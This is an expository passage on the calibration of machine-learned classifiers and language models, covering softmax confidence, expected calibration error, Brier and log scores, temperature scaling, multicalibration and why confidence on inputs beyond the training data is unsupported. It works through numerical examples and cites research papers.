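# Overconfidence and Calibration of Machine-Learned Predictors Beyond Their Training Data

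## What a learned predictor's confidence is, and what calibration means

A machine-learned predictor is a function that a computer fits to examples. It takes an input, such as a photograph or a medical record, and returns an answer, usually with a probability for each possible answer. The predictor's confidence is the probability it assigns to the answer it returns. People use that number to decide whether to act on the answer, check it or ignore it, so they need to know how far they can trust it.

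A classifier whose only classes are the handwritten digits 0 to 9 has to divide 100% probability among them, even when it is shown a letter from Devanagari, the script of Hindi. It could give each digit 10%. But in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018), a neural network trained only on digits gave most Devanagari characters a high probability of being some digit.

One can object to this in two ways. The first objection is that, if the letters belong to the population of cases on which we judge the classifier, its confidence on them is far above its accuracy, which is zero. The second is that a collection of digits gives no grounds for near-certainty that this letter is a 3, so the confidence is unsupported whether or not the answer happens to be right. We can settle the first objection by counting how often the classifier is right, and most of the theory of calibration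 is about how to do this counting.

### How a classifier comes to output probabilities

Supervised training starts from a collection of inputs labeled with the right answers, such as images of handwritten digits. The developer picks a family of functions with adjustable numbers (the parameters), and a training algorithm changes these numbers step by step until the function's answers on the examples fit the labels well. The training distribution is the population that the examples come from. For a digit classifier, it is something like "digits as certain people wrote them, scanned in a certain way". Nobody can describe this population exactly, and the developer has only a sample from it.

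The last layer of a neural classifier produces one real number per class, called a logit. Logits can be negative or very large, so they are not yet probabilities. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive and the division makes the terms add up to one. The largest $p_k$ is the confidence.

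The confidence depends only on the differences between logits, because adding the same amount to all of them multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. Suppose one of ten logits is 5 above the other nine, which are equal. The confidence is then $e^5/(e^5+9)$, about 94%, whether the winning logit is 12 and the rest are 7, or the winning logit is 2 and the rest are −3. So an input that matches all ten digits badly, but one of them less badly, can get the same confidence as a cleanly written digit. Dhamija and colleagues point out that researchers noticed early on that softmax can strongly favour a class even when its logit has barely responded to the input. Most models in practical use still cannot signal "I don't know", as Valdenegro-Toro (2026) tells students in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*.

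Training also needs a measure of how badly the probabilities fit the labels. The usual one is the cross-entropy loss, also known as log loss or negative log-likelihood:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $p(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the right label of example $i$. The loss is 0.11 when this probability is 0.9, 4.6 when it is 0.01, and infinite when it is zero. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, restate the standard result that the expected loss over the whole distribution is lowest exactly when the predicted probabilities match the true ones, meaning the frequencies with which each label occurs for a given input.

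Training does not guarantee trustworthy confidence, because the training algorithm works with a finite sample. Guo and colleagues observe that once a large network classifies nearly all of its training examples correctly, raising its confidence can still lower the loss, regardless of how this affects its probabilities on new digits. The loss also sums over training inputs only, so it doesn't depend on what the function returns for a Devanagari letter.

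A language model is also a predictor. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every next fragment of a word). We can read its confidence in an answer from those probabilities, or ask the model to state it in words or as a number.

### Calibration

The standard picture of calibration is a weather forecaster. In Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), a forecaster announces a probability of rain every day. Collect all the days on which he said 30 percent. If it rained on 30 percent of them in the long run, and the same holds for the other numbers he uses, he is well calibrated. For a classifier the event in question is "the chosen answer is right", and the condition becomes

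$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the chosen answer, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. In words: the probability of being correct, given confidence $p$, is $p$. The outer $P$ refers to a population of cases, and the definition means nothing until someone says which population. The same predictor can satisfy it on one population and fail it badly on another.

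Meteorologists were checking forecasts this way long before Dawid. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts into bands of ten percentage points. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53% of the time. Most of the forecasts were slightly too low.

A single forecast can't show whether a classifier is calibrated. If the classifier is 70% confident in an answer, its confidence is off by 0.3 if the answer is right and by 0.7 if it is wrong. Lane (2025) explains in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* that ten such answers are perfectly calibrated if seven are right. According to Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, calibrated probabilities let you predict how many of the events will happen, but not which ones. Höltgen's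 own criterion is looser than Dawid's because it requires only that the probabilities over some chosen set of events add up to the number that occur.

Dawid's main result concerns a forecaster who learns each day's outcome before making the next forecast, and whose probabilities obey the laws of probability. Such a forecaster must assign probability one to being well calibrated in the long run, however bad his record looks so far. Dawid saw this as a serious difficulty for the theory that rational belief is just belief that obeys those laws. It also means that a forecaster's faith in his own calibration is no evidence for it, so one has to check it by comparing his forecasts with what happened.

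The definition above covers only the top answer. Silva Filho and colleagues stress that this is a much weaker requirement than calibrating the whole list of probabilities, and that later researchers have not always noticed the difference. A classifier of medical scans might be right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident, and still divide the remaining 20% wrongly between a harmless cyst and a tumour.

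### Measuring the gap

In practice confidence values rarely repeat exactly, so analysts sort predictions into bins, say ten bins of equal width, and compare average confidence with accuracy inside each one. A reliability diagram plots the result, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A calibrated predictor lies on the diagonal, and points below the diagonal mean overconfidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

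$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, and $n$ is the total.

Suppose a classifier makes twenty predictions. Ten have confidence 0.9, and seven of those are right. The other ten have confidence 0.6, and six of those are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2 in the first bin and zero in the second. Each bin holds half the predictions, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.10. The classifier is overconfident overall, with an average confidence of 0.75 against an accuracy of 0.65.

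ECE can rise while average overconfidence falls, because ECE does not depend on the direction of the gap between confidence and accuracy. If eight of the 0.6 predictions had been right instead of six, average confidence and accuracy would both have been 0.75, so there would have been no overconfidence on average, but the ECE would have doubled to 0.20. With a single bin for all twenty predictions, the ECE in that case would have been zero.

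This dependence on bins causes problems in practice. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model, stated its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 while answering a multiple-choice exam. Its confidence scores clustered at a few values such as 90, 95 and 100, and the measured ECE differed by up to about 13% in relative terms between ten bins and twenty.

Finer bins do not solve the problem. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives an example with two equally common inputs, one always labeled 0 and the other always labeled 1. A predictor that gives label 1 a probability of 0.5 on both inputs has an ECE of zero. If those probabilities change to 0.499 for the first input and 0.501 for the second, the exact, unbinned ECE rises to 0.499, even though the predictor has barely changed and has, if anything, improved. The binned ECE of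 the changed predictor is either about zero or about 0.5, depending on whether the number of bins is odd or even. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no method can consistently estimate the squared version of ECE from finite data without extra assumptions. A single ECE figure is therefore a rough guide, and small differences between two predictors may come from the binning.

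### Scores that reward honest probabilities

The Brier score, which does not use bins, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. In the example, each right answer at 0.9 adds $0.1^2 = 0.01$ to the total and each wrong one adds $0.9^2 = 0.81$. Each right answer at 0.6 adds 0.16 and each wrong one adds 0.36. The total over the twenty predictions is 4.9, so the Brier score is 0.245. Almost half of that total comes from the three wrong answers at 0.9.

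Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted a score that forecasters could not play. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that existing systems tempted forecasters to announce something other than what they expected. To see why his score removes the temptation, suppose a forecaster believes that rain has probability $q$ and announces $p$. By his own lights, his expected score is

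$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2.$$

The forecaster cannot change the first term, and the second is smallest when $p = q$, so he minimizes his expected penalty by reporting the probability he believes. If he believes 0.7, his expected penalty is 0.21 if he reports 0.7 and 0.30 if he reports 1. Brier wrote that a forecaster is "fooling nobody but himself" if he reports only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

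A score is strictly proper if forecasters get the best expected score only by stating their actual belief. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) sets out this definition for forecasts of every kind. Log loss is strictly proper too. Its expected value is $-q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$, and setting the derivative to zero again gives $p = q$. Some sensible-looking scores are not strictly proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who believes 0.7 would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 0.7 but only 0.30 for saying 1, so exaggerating would lower the expected penalty.

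### Why calibration is not knowledge

A proper score rewards a forecaster for reporting his beliefs, but it cannot make them informative, and calibration requires even less. If it rains in a town on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated. Dawid gave this example in 1982 to explain why calibration alone does not make forecasts good. The forecasts are useful to someone who wants to know how many wet days to expect in a year, but not to someone deciding about tomorrow, because they are the same before a storm as before a clear sky.

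The twenty predictions are a numerical example of this. We can correct the classifier by changing its 0.9s to 0.7s, which is roughly the kind of correction that temperature scaling makes by dividing all the logits by one constant. Or we can discard the classifier's confidence and assign the overall accuracy, 0.65, to every answer.

| Confidence attached to the answers | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
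| 0.9 for the first ten, 0.6 for the rest | 0.10 | 0.245 |
| 0.7 for the first ten, 0.6 for the rest | 0 | 0.225 |
| 0.65 for all twenty | 0 | 0.2275 |

Both repairs reduce the ECE to zero. The constant 0.65 even has a better Brier score than the original classifier, which gives a fair idea of how much the three confident errors worsened the original's score. Its Brier score is slightly worse than that of the first repair, which keeps the little information the classifier had about which answers were more likely to be correct.

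Silva Filho and colleagues show that any proper score splits into a calibration loss and a refinement loss, which comes from giving the same probability to cases that turn out differently. The classifier's score of 0.245 consists of a calibration loss of 0.02 and a refinement loss of 0.225. Recalibration can remove the calibration loss, but only better information about the individual cases can reduce the refinement loss. Brier's forecasters had some of this information. On ten forecasts during which it rained three times, they scored 0.19, where a constant 30 percent would have scored 0.42 (his version of the score runs from 0 to 2, twice the modern one). Gneiting and Raftery therefore advise making forecasts as sharp (concentrated on particular outcomes) as possible while keeping them calibrated.

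Calibration is still useful because it lets a user act on forecasts as if they were true probabilities. Gopalan and Hu consider someone who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by being caught in the rain without one. Given the true probabilities, the best rule is to carry the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%, and this rule is still the best use of a forecast that is only calibrated. A user of the 30-percent forecaster would therefore carry an umbrella every day.

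The guarantee holds on average over the population, but not for each kind of case within it. Gopalan and Hu describe a predictor of disease risk that is calibrated across patients as a whole but miscalibrated for those with a certain medical history. If such patients are rare, their miscalibration adds little to the overall calibration error, so a doctor who checks only that figure will keep trusting the predictor for these patients.

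## Why calibration on familiar inputs does not carry over to new ones

Developers usually train a predictor to minimize a proper loss such as log loss, and seldom train it to be calibrated. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that minimizing a proper loss doesn't in general produce calibration, and they work out when it does. Many developers expect calibration to come with minimizing the loss. For example, according to the user guide of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, logistic regression gives well-calibrated probabilities by default because it minimizes log loss directly.

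### Why minimizing a loss tends to produce calibration

Some rules adjust a predictor's output without using the input again, such as "change every 0.9 to 0.7." Błasiok and colleagues prove that a predictor is perfectly calibrated on a population exactly when no such rule lowers its expected loss on that population.

Among all the cases to which a calibrated predictor gives probability $v$, the event happens in a fraction $v$, so replacing $v$ with any other single number cannot lower a proper loss. If a predictor instead gives 0.9 to events that happen 70% of the time, changing its 0.9s to 0.7s lowers the loss, as it did for the twenty predictions in the previous section.

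Real predictors are never perfectly calibrated, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove an approximate version. It uses a measure called the smooth calibration error, which has no bins:

$$\text{smCE} = \sup_{w}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[(y - f(x))\,w(f(x))\bigr]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the predicted probability that the label $y$ is 1, and $w$ ranges over all weight functions with values between −1 and 1 that never change faster than the prediction itself. Let the gap be the largest reduction in the Brier score that one can get by adding a correction to each prediction, where the correction is also not allowed to change faster than the prediction. Then

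$$\text{smCE}^2 \le \text{gap} \le 2\,\text{smCE}.$$

For example, if no gentle correction can lower the Brier score by more than 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. Unlike ECE, this measure also has no sudden jumps. The predictor with outputs 0.499 and 0.501, which had an exact ECE of 0.499, has a smooth calibration error of about 0.0005.

Logistic regression can be miscalibrated because it cannot make the corrections that would help. Suppose half of all cases have label 0 and a measurement $x$ spread evenly between −3 and 1, while the other half have label 1 and $x$ spread evenly between −1 and 3. Below −1 the label is always 0, between −1 and 1 both labels are equally likely, and above 1 the label is always 1. The true probability of label 1 is therefore a step function with three levels. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, and the best such curve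 is badly miscalibrated.

A deep network is more flexible and could compute almost any gentle correction with a few extra layers, so training has probably already found any correction that would lower the loss. Błasiok and colleagues acknowledge that this last step is heuristic. Their theorem covers yes-or-no labels and concerns the loss on the whole population, which no developer can compute.

### How finite training breaks the link

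Training lowers the loss on the training examples, but the loss on new examples can rise at the same time. Suppose a digit classifier gets every training example right with 94% confidence, as in the earlier example, where the winning logit was 5 above each of the other nine. The training loss is then 0.059. If the training algorithm doubles all the logits, the confidence rises to 99.96% and the training loss falls to 0.0004, although no answer changes.

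Suppose also that the classifier is right on 90% of new digits, with the same distance between its logits. On these digits the doubling raises the loss from 0.56 to 1.00, because the classifier now assigns the true digit a probability of only 1 in 22,000 when it is wrong. The doubling also increases the amount by which confidence exceeds accuracy from 4 percentage points to 10.

Guo and colleagues documented this pattern in 2017 by measuring ECE for 19 combinations of network and dataset. The datasets included photographs of birds and cars, house numbers, news articles and film reviews. ECE was typically between 4% and 10%. The highest was 16.53%, for a 110-layer network trained on 45,000 small photographs in 100 classes from the CIFAR-100 dataset. A much smaller network of a 1998 design had an ECE of 4.85% on the same dataset, though it was less accurate.

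Late in the training of a similar 110-layer network, the log loss on test images got worse while the share of wrong answers fell from 29% to 27%. The network got better at choosing answers but worse at assigning probabilities to them. ECE also grew when Guo and colleagues made networks deeper or wider, or weakened the penalty on large parameters. They did not claim to have shown causation.

These figures describe older networks, and newer ones behave differently. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested three recent image networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found all three underconfident. ConvNeXt, one of the three, was right 86.2% of the time but had an ECE of 0.094, against 0.038 for an older and less accurate network. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that newer networks train on so much data that the training loss and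 the population loss nearly coincide, which should make them calibrated, but this can't fully explain how they behave. A likely reason for the underconfidence is that recent training recipes add strong regularization (measures that discourage extreme outputs or close fits to single examples), so the networks no longer minimize a plain proper loss.

### Temperature scaling

If a simple correction lowers the loss on new cases, a developer can just apply it. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed for this purpose, divides every logit by one positive number $T$ before the softmax:

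$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence and a temperature below 1 raises it. As $T$ grows without limit, the probability of every class approaches $1/K$.

The developer trains the network as usual, freezes its parameters, and then searches for the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on a validation set of labeled examples kept out of training. The search takes a fraction of a second because $T$ is a single number. For the digit classifier with doubled logits, the best $T$ is about 2.28. It shrinks the distance between the logits from 10 to 4.4 and lowers the confidence from 99.96% to 90%, which matches the accuracy. The loss on new digits drops from 1.00 to 0.54.

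Dividing all the logits by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged, so the network gives the same answers with the same accuracy.

In 2017, temperature scaling cut the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26% and beat most of the more elaborate corrections. Matrix scaling, one of these, computes each new logit as a weighted mix of all the old ones. With 100 classes, it had to fit 10,100 parameters to 5,000 validation images, and it raised the network's ECE to 25.49%. Temperature scaling also corrects underconfidence. Hekler and colleagues used it to cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016.

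Guo and colleagues assumed that the training, validation and test examples all come from the same distribution. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) contains a similar warning that recalibration needs fresh and representative data, and may need further correction if the population changes. For example, if the digit classifier is shown a Devanagari letter and its winning logit is 10 above the others, that prediction also now gets a confidence of 90%, but a validation set of digits provides no evidence about whether 90% is sensible for that letter. Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling can even worsen a network's calibration on heavily corrupted photographs.

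One number can also be too crude on familiar inputs. Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *A Uniform Confidence Phenomenon in Deep Learning and its Implications for Calibration*, trained five kinds of image network until the networks made no errors on their 5,000 training images, then sampled random points around each image. The average probability the networks gave that image's class stayed close to 1 out to about 20 or 30% of the distance to the nearest image from another class, even when the training labels were random.

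This matters where classes overlap, because a new input can then lie close to a training example and still belong to a different class. Chidambaram and Ge prove that, for a broad family of overlapping classes, such a network is no better calibrated than random guessing when the numbers of classes and examples are large, even with the best possible temperature, chosen using the true probabilities. Changing the training does help. When they trained with Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels in the same proportions, the plateau of near-certainty disappeared.

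Temperature scaling normally assumes that every input has one right label. People often disagree about labels, and *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) measured how much this matters. The experiment used three image classifiers and language models of three sizes. For two sets of sentence pairs, the language models judged whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. About 50 people had labeled each image, and 100 had judged each sentence pair.

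Dogah fitted one temperature to single labels, as is usual, and another to the shares of people who chose each label. Dogah then compared their Brier scores against those shares, on examples used in neither fit. The single-label temperature did worse in all nine cases, by an average of 0.003 for images and 0.079 for sentences. The temperature fitted to people's shares was 1.26 to 3.48 times as high, so the usual procedure had left the classifiers more certain than the human judges were as a group. Isotonic regression, which corrects probabilities by fitting a rising step function to them, had the same problem.

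Dogah chose one of the two temperatures to minimize the same score used in the comparison, so the direction of this result was almost inevitable. The size of the difference is more informative, but it is substantial only for sentences. Even there, some of it may have another source, because the sentence pairs come from a collection of unusually ambiguous cases and may differ from the validation examples in more than how Dogah scored them. The largest differences, up to 0.134, come from a set on which the models were right only about half the time. None of the models had more than 340 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

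### Calibration is an average over one mix of cases

Suppose a hospital uses a classifier on scans from two machines, and consider only the scans on which its confidence is 0.8. It is right on 90% of those from the new machine and on 50% of those from the old one. Three quarters of the scans come from the new machine, so the accuracy is

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.80,$$

and the classifier is perfectly calibrated at this level of confidence. Another hospital installs the same classifier, but there only a quarter of these scans come from a new machine. The accuracy is now

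$$0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.5 = 0.60.$$

The classifier is overconfident by 20 percentage points at the second hospital, even though its parameters and its accuracy on scans from each machine have not changed.

In general, if group $g$ makes up a share $s_g$ of the cases at some confidence, and the predictor is right on a fraction $a_g$ of them, its accuracy at that confidence is $\sum_g s_g a_g$. Calibration fixes this sum for one set of shares but hardly constrains the individual $a_g$, so the predictor may be miscalibrated on a particular group or on a population with different shares. In the example, the accuracy is $0.5 + 0.4s$, where $s$ is the share of scans from the new machine, and it equals 0.8 only when $s$ is 0.75. The second hospital could refit the temperature on its own scans, but the new temperature would be wrong for the first hospital.

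The theorem of Błasiok and colleagues doesn't help here. In the first hospital, no adjustment of the 0.8s can lower the loss, because an adjustment that depends only on the output treats scans from both machines alike. The Brier score on these scans is 0.16. A classifier that took account of the machine could give 0.9 for scans from one and 0.5 for scans from the other, which would lower the score to 0.13.

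The difference of 0.03 is the grouping loss, which Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) study in *Beyond calibration*. It is the part of the refinement loss that comes from giving the same confidence to cases whose true probabilities differ. The rest of the refinement loss comes from randomness that no predictor can remove.

Nobody can observe true probabilities, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimated a lower bound on grouping loss. For 15 image networks trained on ordinary photographs, they collected images with similar confidence, split them into regions according to the network's internal representation, and compared accuracy between the regions. They found little or no grouping loss on other ordinary photographs. On paintings, toys, tattoos and origami of the same objects, most of the networks had a substantial amount, and it remained after recalibration on such images. One recalibrated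 network was calibrated overall but strongly overconfident in one region and underconfident in another. A language model trained on five topics likewise had more grouping loss on five new topics than on the original ones. Because the estimate is a lower bound, the low figures on familiar data do not prove that inputs with similar confidence have similar true probabilities.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues point out that guarantees for individuals are impossible in general, so dividing the population ever more finely does not generally produce a guarantee for each single input. The same obstacle limits conformal prediction, which returns a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen average rate.

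### Multicalibration

Short of that, one can demand calibration on many groups at once. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced this idea as multicalibration, to address fairness. A lender could give every member of a poor community that community's average chance of repaying a loan. These predictions would be calibrated for the community, but the lender would still turn away the community's most reliable borrowers.

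A predictor is multicalibrated for a collection of groups if it is approximately calibrated within each one. The groups may overlap, and there can be very many of them, such as every group defined by a combination of four attributes. The collection cannot contain every conceivable group, because one would be "the people who later failed to repay", and only a perfect predictor is calibrated on that group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore restrict the collection to groups that make up at least a minimum share of the population and that a computation of limited complexity can identify from the available data.

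Their algorithm starts from any predictor and searches for a group in which predictions of a similar level differ from the average outcome by more than a chosen tolerance. It shifts those predictions towards the average outcome and repeats the search until it finds no more such cases. Each correction reduces the squared error, so multicalibration need not reduce accuracy. In the example of the two scanners, the algorithm would change the predictions of 0.8 to about 0.9 for the new machine and 0.5 for the old one. The average confidence in the second hospital would then be 0.60, equal to the accuracy there.

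A multicalibrated predictor can stay calibrated when the mix of groups changes, if the collection of groups it was calibrated on includes those whose shares change. Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, prove a version of this for estimates of averages. They also tested a weaker relative of multicalibration, which only requires the average prediction in each group to be right, on two US health surveys of about 20,000 people each. Predictors trained on one survey, where the 15-year death rate was 27.7%, were used to estimate the rate in the other, where it was 17.6%. An ordinary predictor was off by 1.1 percentage points, and one corrected on many groups was off by 0.5. The correction reduced the error from 6.0 points to 1.8 for people aged 18 to 24, of whom 2.2% died, but increased it from 0.5 to 2.2 for people over 75.

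The proof needs two assumptions. The first is that the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. If the old scanner deteriorates until the classifier is right on only 30% of its scans, a confidence of 0.5 is too high, and checking earlier scans would not have revealed this. The second is that the chosen collection can express how the population has changed. When Kim and colleagues used a logistic formula to exaggerate the differences between two voter surveys, a predictor corrected with decision trees made considerable errors. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) extends the guarantee from averages to multicalibration itself, under a similar condition on how the population changes.

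Multicalibration also takes more data. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), reducing the calibration error to $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples for ordinary calibration. Multicalibration takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$ if the number of groups may grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. For an error of 1%, that means ten thousand examples for ordinary calibration and a million for multicalibration, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With a small, fixed list of groups, the difference mostly disappears.

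Ordinary training may partly calibrate some predictors across different groups of inputs. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) relates ordinary training of large networks to calibration on groups that much smaller networks can recognize. In the experiments in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025), ordinary training sometimes left little to correct, but a separate correction generally still reduced the error. Such corrections are useful in genetics, where programs that predict whether a mutation causes disease can look calibrated overall but be systematically wrong for some kinds of mutation. *Calibrated Variant Effect Prediction at the Residue Level Using Conditional Score Distributions* describes a correction based on properties of the affected position in the protein. The correction also made several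 of these programs better at separating harmful from harmless mutations.

All of these methods need labeled examples from a group to measure how far off the predictions are for that group. A developer can add "scans from the old machine" to the collection of groups because the training data contain such scans. The data cannot include scans from a machine built after the hospital collected its data, so the developer cannot use them to check predictions for that machine.

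## When an input lies beyond the training data and confidence exceeds the evidence

A scan from the new machine is one example of an input beyond the training data. That phrase has at least four meanings, and how much confidence in an answer is justified depends on which one applies.

### Four meanings of "beyond the training data"

One meaning of "beyond the training data" is geometric. An image of 784 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, so we can treat it as a point in 784-dimensional space. The convex hull of a set of images contains every blend of those images, in any proportions. For points on a sheet of paper, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, call a prediction interpolation if the input lies inside the hull of the training examples, and extrapolation if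 it lies outside.

By this definition, nearly every prediction about an image is extrapolation. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions. When $d$ is large, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull of the earlier points unless there are more than about $2^{d/2}/d$ of them, which is 11 trillion for 100 dimensions. They also tested real photographs, using the 512 numbers that a trained network computes internally for each one. With 10 of these numbers chosen at random, 90% of new ImageNet photographs lay inside the hull of a million training photographs. With 20 the share was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%.

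Image classifiers get many photographs that lie outside the hull right, so being outside it is no reason by itself to distrust an answer. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputes the measurement and finds that most test examples do lie inside the hull in a network's last hidden layer, the final internal representation before the output. But other measures of closeness to the training examples turn out to be more closely related to accuracy, so both papers reject the hull as a guide to accuracy. The hull also includes inputs that it should exclude. For example, it contains the average of a thousand handwritten digits, which is a grey smudge rather than a digit.

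An input can also be beyond the training data because it is improbable under the training distribution. Li and Hoiem, in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, left some breeds out when they trained a classifier to tell cats from dogs. A dog of a missing breed is still a dog, so the correct label is one the classifier can choose, and the rule that links pictures to labels has not changed. They attribute confident errors on such pictures to the training loss barely constraining predictions where training inputs hardly ever occur. "Improbable" is hard to define, though, because probability density depends on how the input is recorded. If squares have side lengths spread evenly between 0 and 1 metre, the density of the lengths is uniform, but the density of the areas is highest near zero.

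Some inputs are of a new kind, and the right answer is not among those the classifier can give. Li and Hoiem give the example of a pizza shown to the cat-and-dog classifier, and they exclude such pictures from their study. The Devanagari letters are another example.

Finally, the rule linking inputs to labels can change. Many people in continental Europe write a 1 with a long upstroke, which an American reader may take for a 7. A classifier trained on American digits would probably label it a 7 with high confidence, because it looks like thousands of 7s in the training data.

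| Input to a classifier trained on American digits | Outside the hull | Improbable | New kind | Changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new digit by one of the same writers | Almost always | No | No | No |
| The average of a thousand training digits | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A Devanagari letter | Almost always | Yes | Yes | No |
| A European 1 that looks like an American 7 | Almost always | No | No | Yes |

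Researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) if the training distribution would rarely or never produce it, although they disagree about the exact criterion. The smudge and the Devanagari letter are OOD, but the European 1 is not, because it looks just like an ordinary 7. It is an example of distribution shift, a broader term for any difference between the training distribution and the cases that arise in use.

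### The argument from many fitting functions

The usual argument that confidence on such inputs is unsupported goes as follows.

1. Many functions fit the training data equally well.
2. They give different answers for the new input.
3. The data give no reason to prefer one of these functions to the others.
4. So high confidence in any one answer is unwarranted.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give the example of predicting whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from whether it is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not. These three features give eight kinds of bowl, and there are $2^8 = 256$ ways to label them as tasty or not tasty. Suppose the training data cover six kinds, none of them tasty. Four of the 256 labelings fit these data, and each of the two remaining kinds is tasty in two of those four and not tasty in the other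 two. The six labels alone don't justify 99% confidence in either answer.

Among all possible functions, there will always be some that fit the training data equally well but give different predictions on other inputs. It is less obvious that this happens among the functions developers get from training. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, looked for it in several fields. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that perform about equally well on new data from the training distribution.

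The simplest example that D'Amour and colleagues give is a standard epidemic model with two parameters. These are the transmission rate $\beta$, which is the number of people each infected person infects per day at the start, and the number of days $D$ a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early case counts can be used to estimate this difference but not the two parameters separately. The rate is 0.1 per day both when $\beta = 0.2$ and $D = 10$ and when $\beta = 0.6$ and $D = 2$. Yet at the peak of the epidemic, about 15% of the population is infected at once in the first case and 1.5% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues found that the forecast depended on the initial value of $D$ used in training.

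Image networks that are equally accurate on ordinary photographs can behave differently on unusual ones. In one experiment, 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common design, differed only in their random seed (the number that starts the computer's random-number generator). All the copies were right on about 76% of ordinary test photographs. On ordinary photographs from the 113 classes that also appear in ObjectNet, a collection with unusual settings and viewpoints, two copies gave different answers 25% of the time. On ObjectNet itself, they differed 51% of the time. Part of this increase comes from lower accuracy, since the copies were right on only 26% of the ObjectNet photographs and two copies can both be wrong but give different answers. Heavily pixelated photographs provide clearer evidence. Accuracy on them varied between copies with a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points, compared with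 0.1 on ordinary photographs.

A network's confidence can depend on the random seed used in training. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects eye disease in diabetic patients, each with a different seed. Two of the copies had nearly the same calibration on images from the four types of camera in the training data, but markedly different calibration on images from a fifth type. The curves for the fifth type are rough because they are based on only 287 images.

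The random seed used to train an image classifier has no bearing on what a photograph shows. If a different seed would have produced a different answer, near-certainty in the original answer seems unwarranted. Agreement between networks trained with different seeds is less informative than disagreement, because networks trained in the same way may all make the same mistake.

### Grue, no free lunch and inductive bias

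The argument as it stands proves too much, because if every conceivable function counts, then for any new input, some functions that fit the data will disagree, even when the input is an ordinary digit by a writer whose digits are in the training data.

In 1954, the philosopher Nelson Goodman used an invented colour, "grue", to show that the same observations can support conflicting predictions. An object is grue if it is green and examined before some chosen future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the observations equally well but give different predictions for emeralds first examined after the date. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that even if we knew that extrapolating past patterns was justified, we would not know which pattern to extrapolate. Likewise, for every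 digit classifier there is another that gives the same answers until the chosen date and then swaps 3 and 8.

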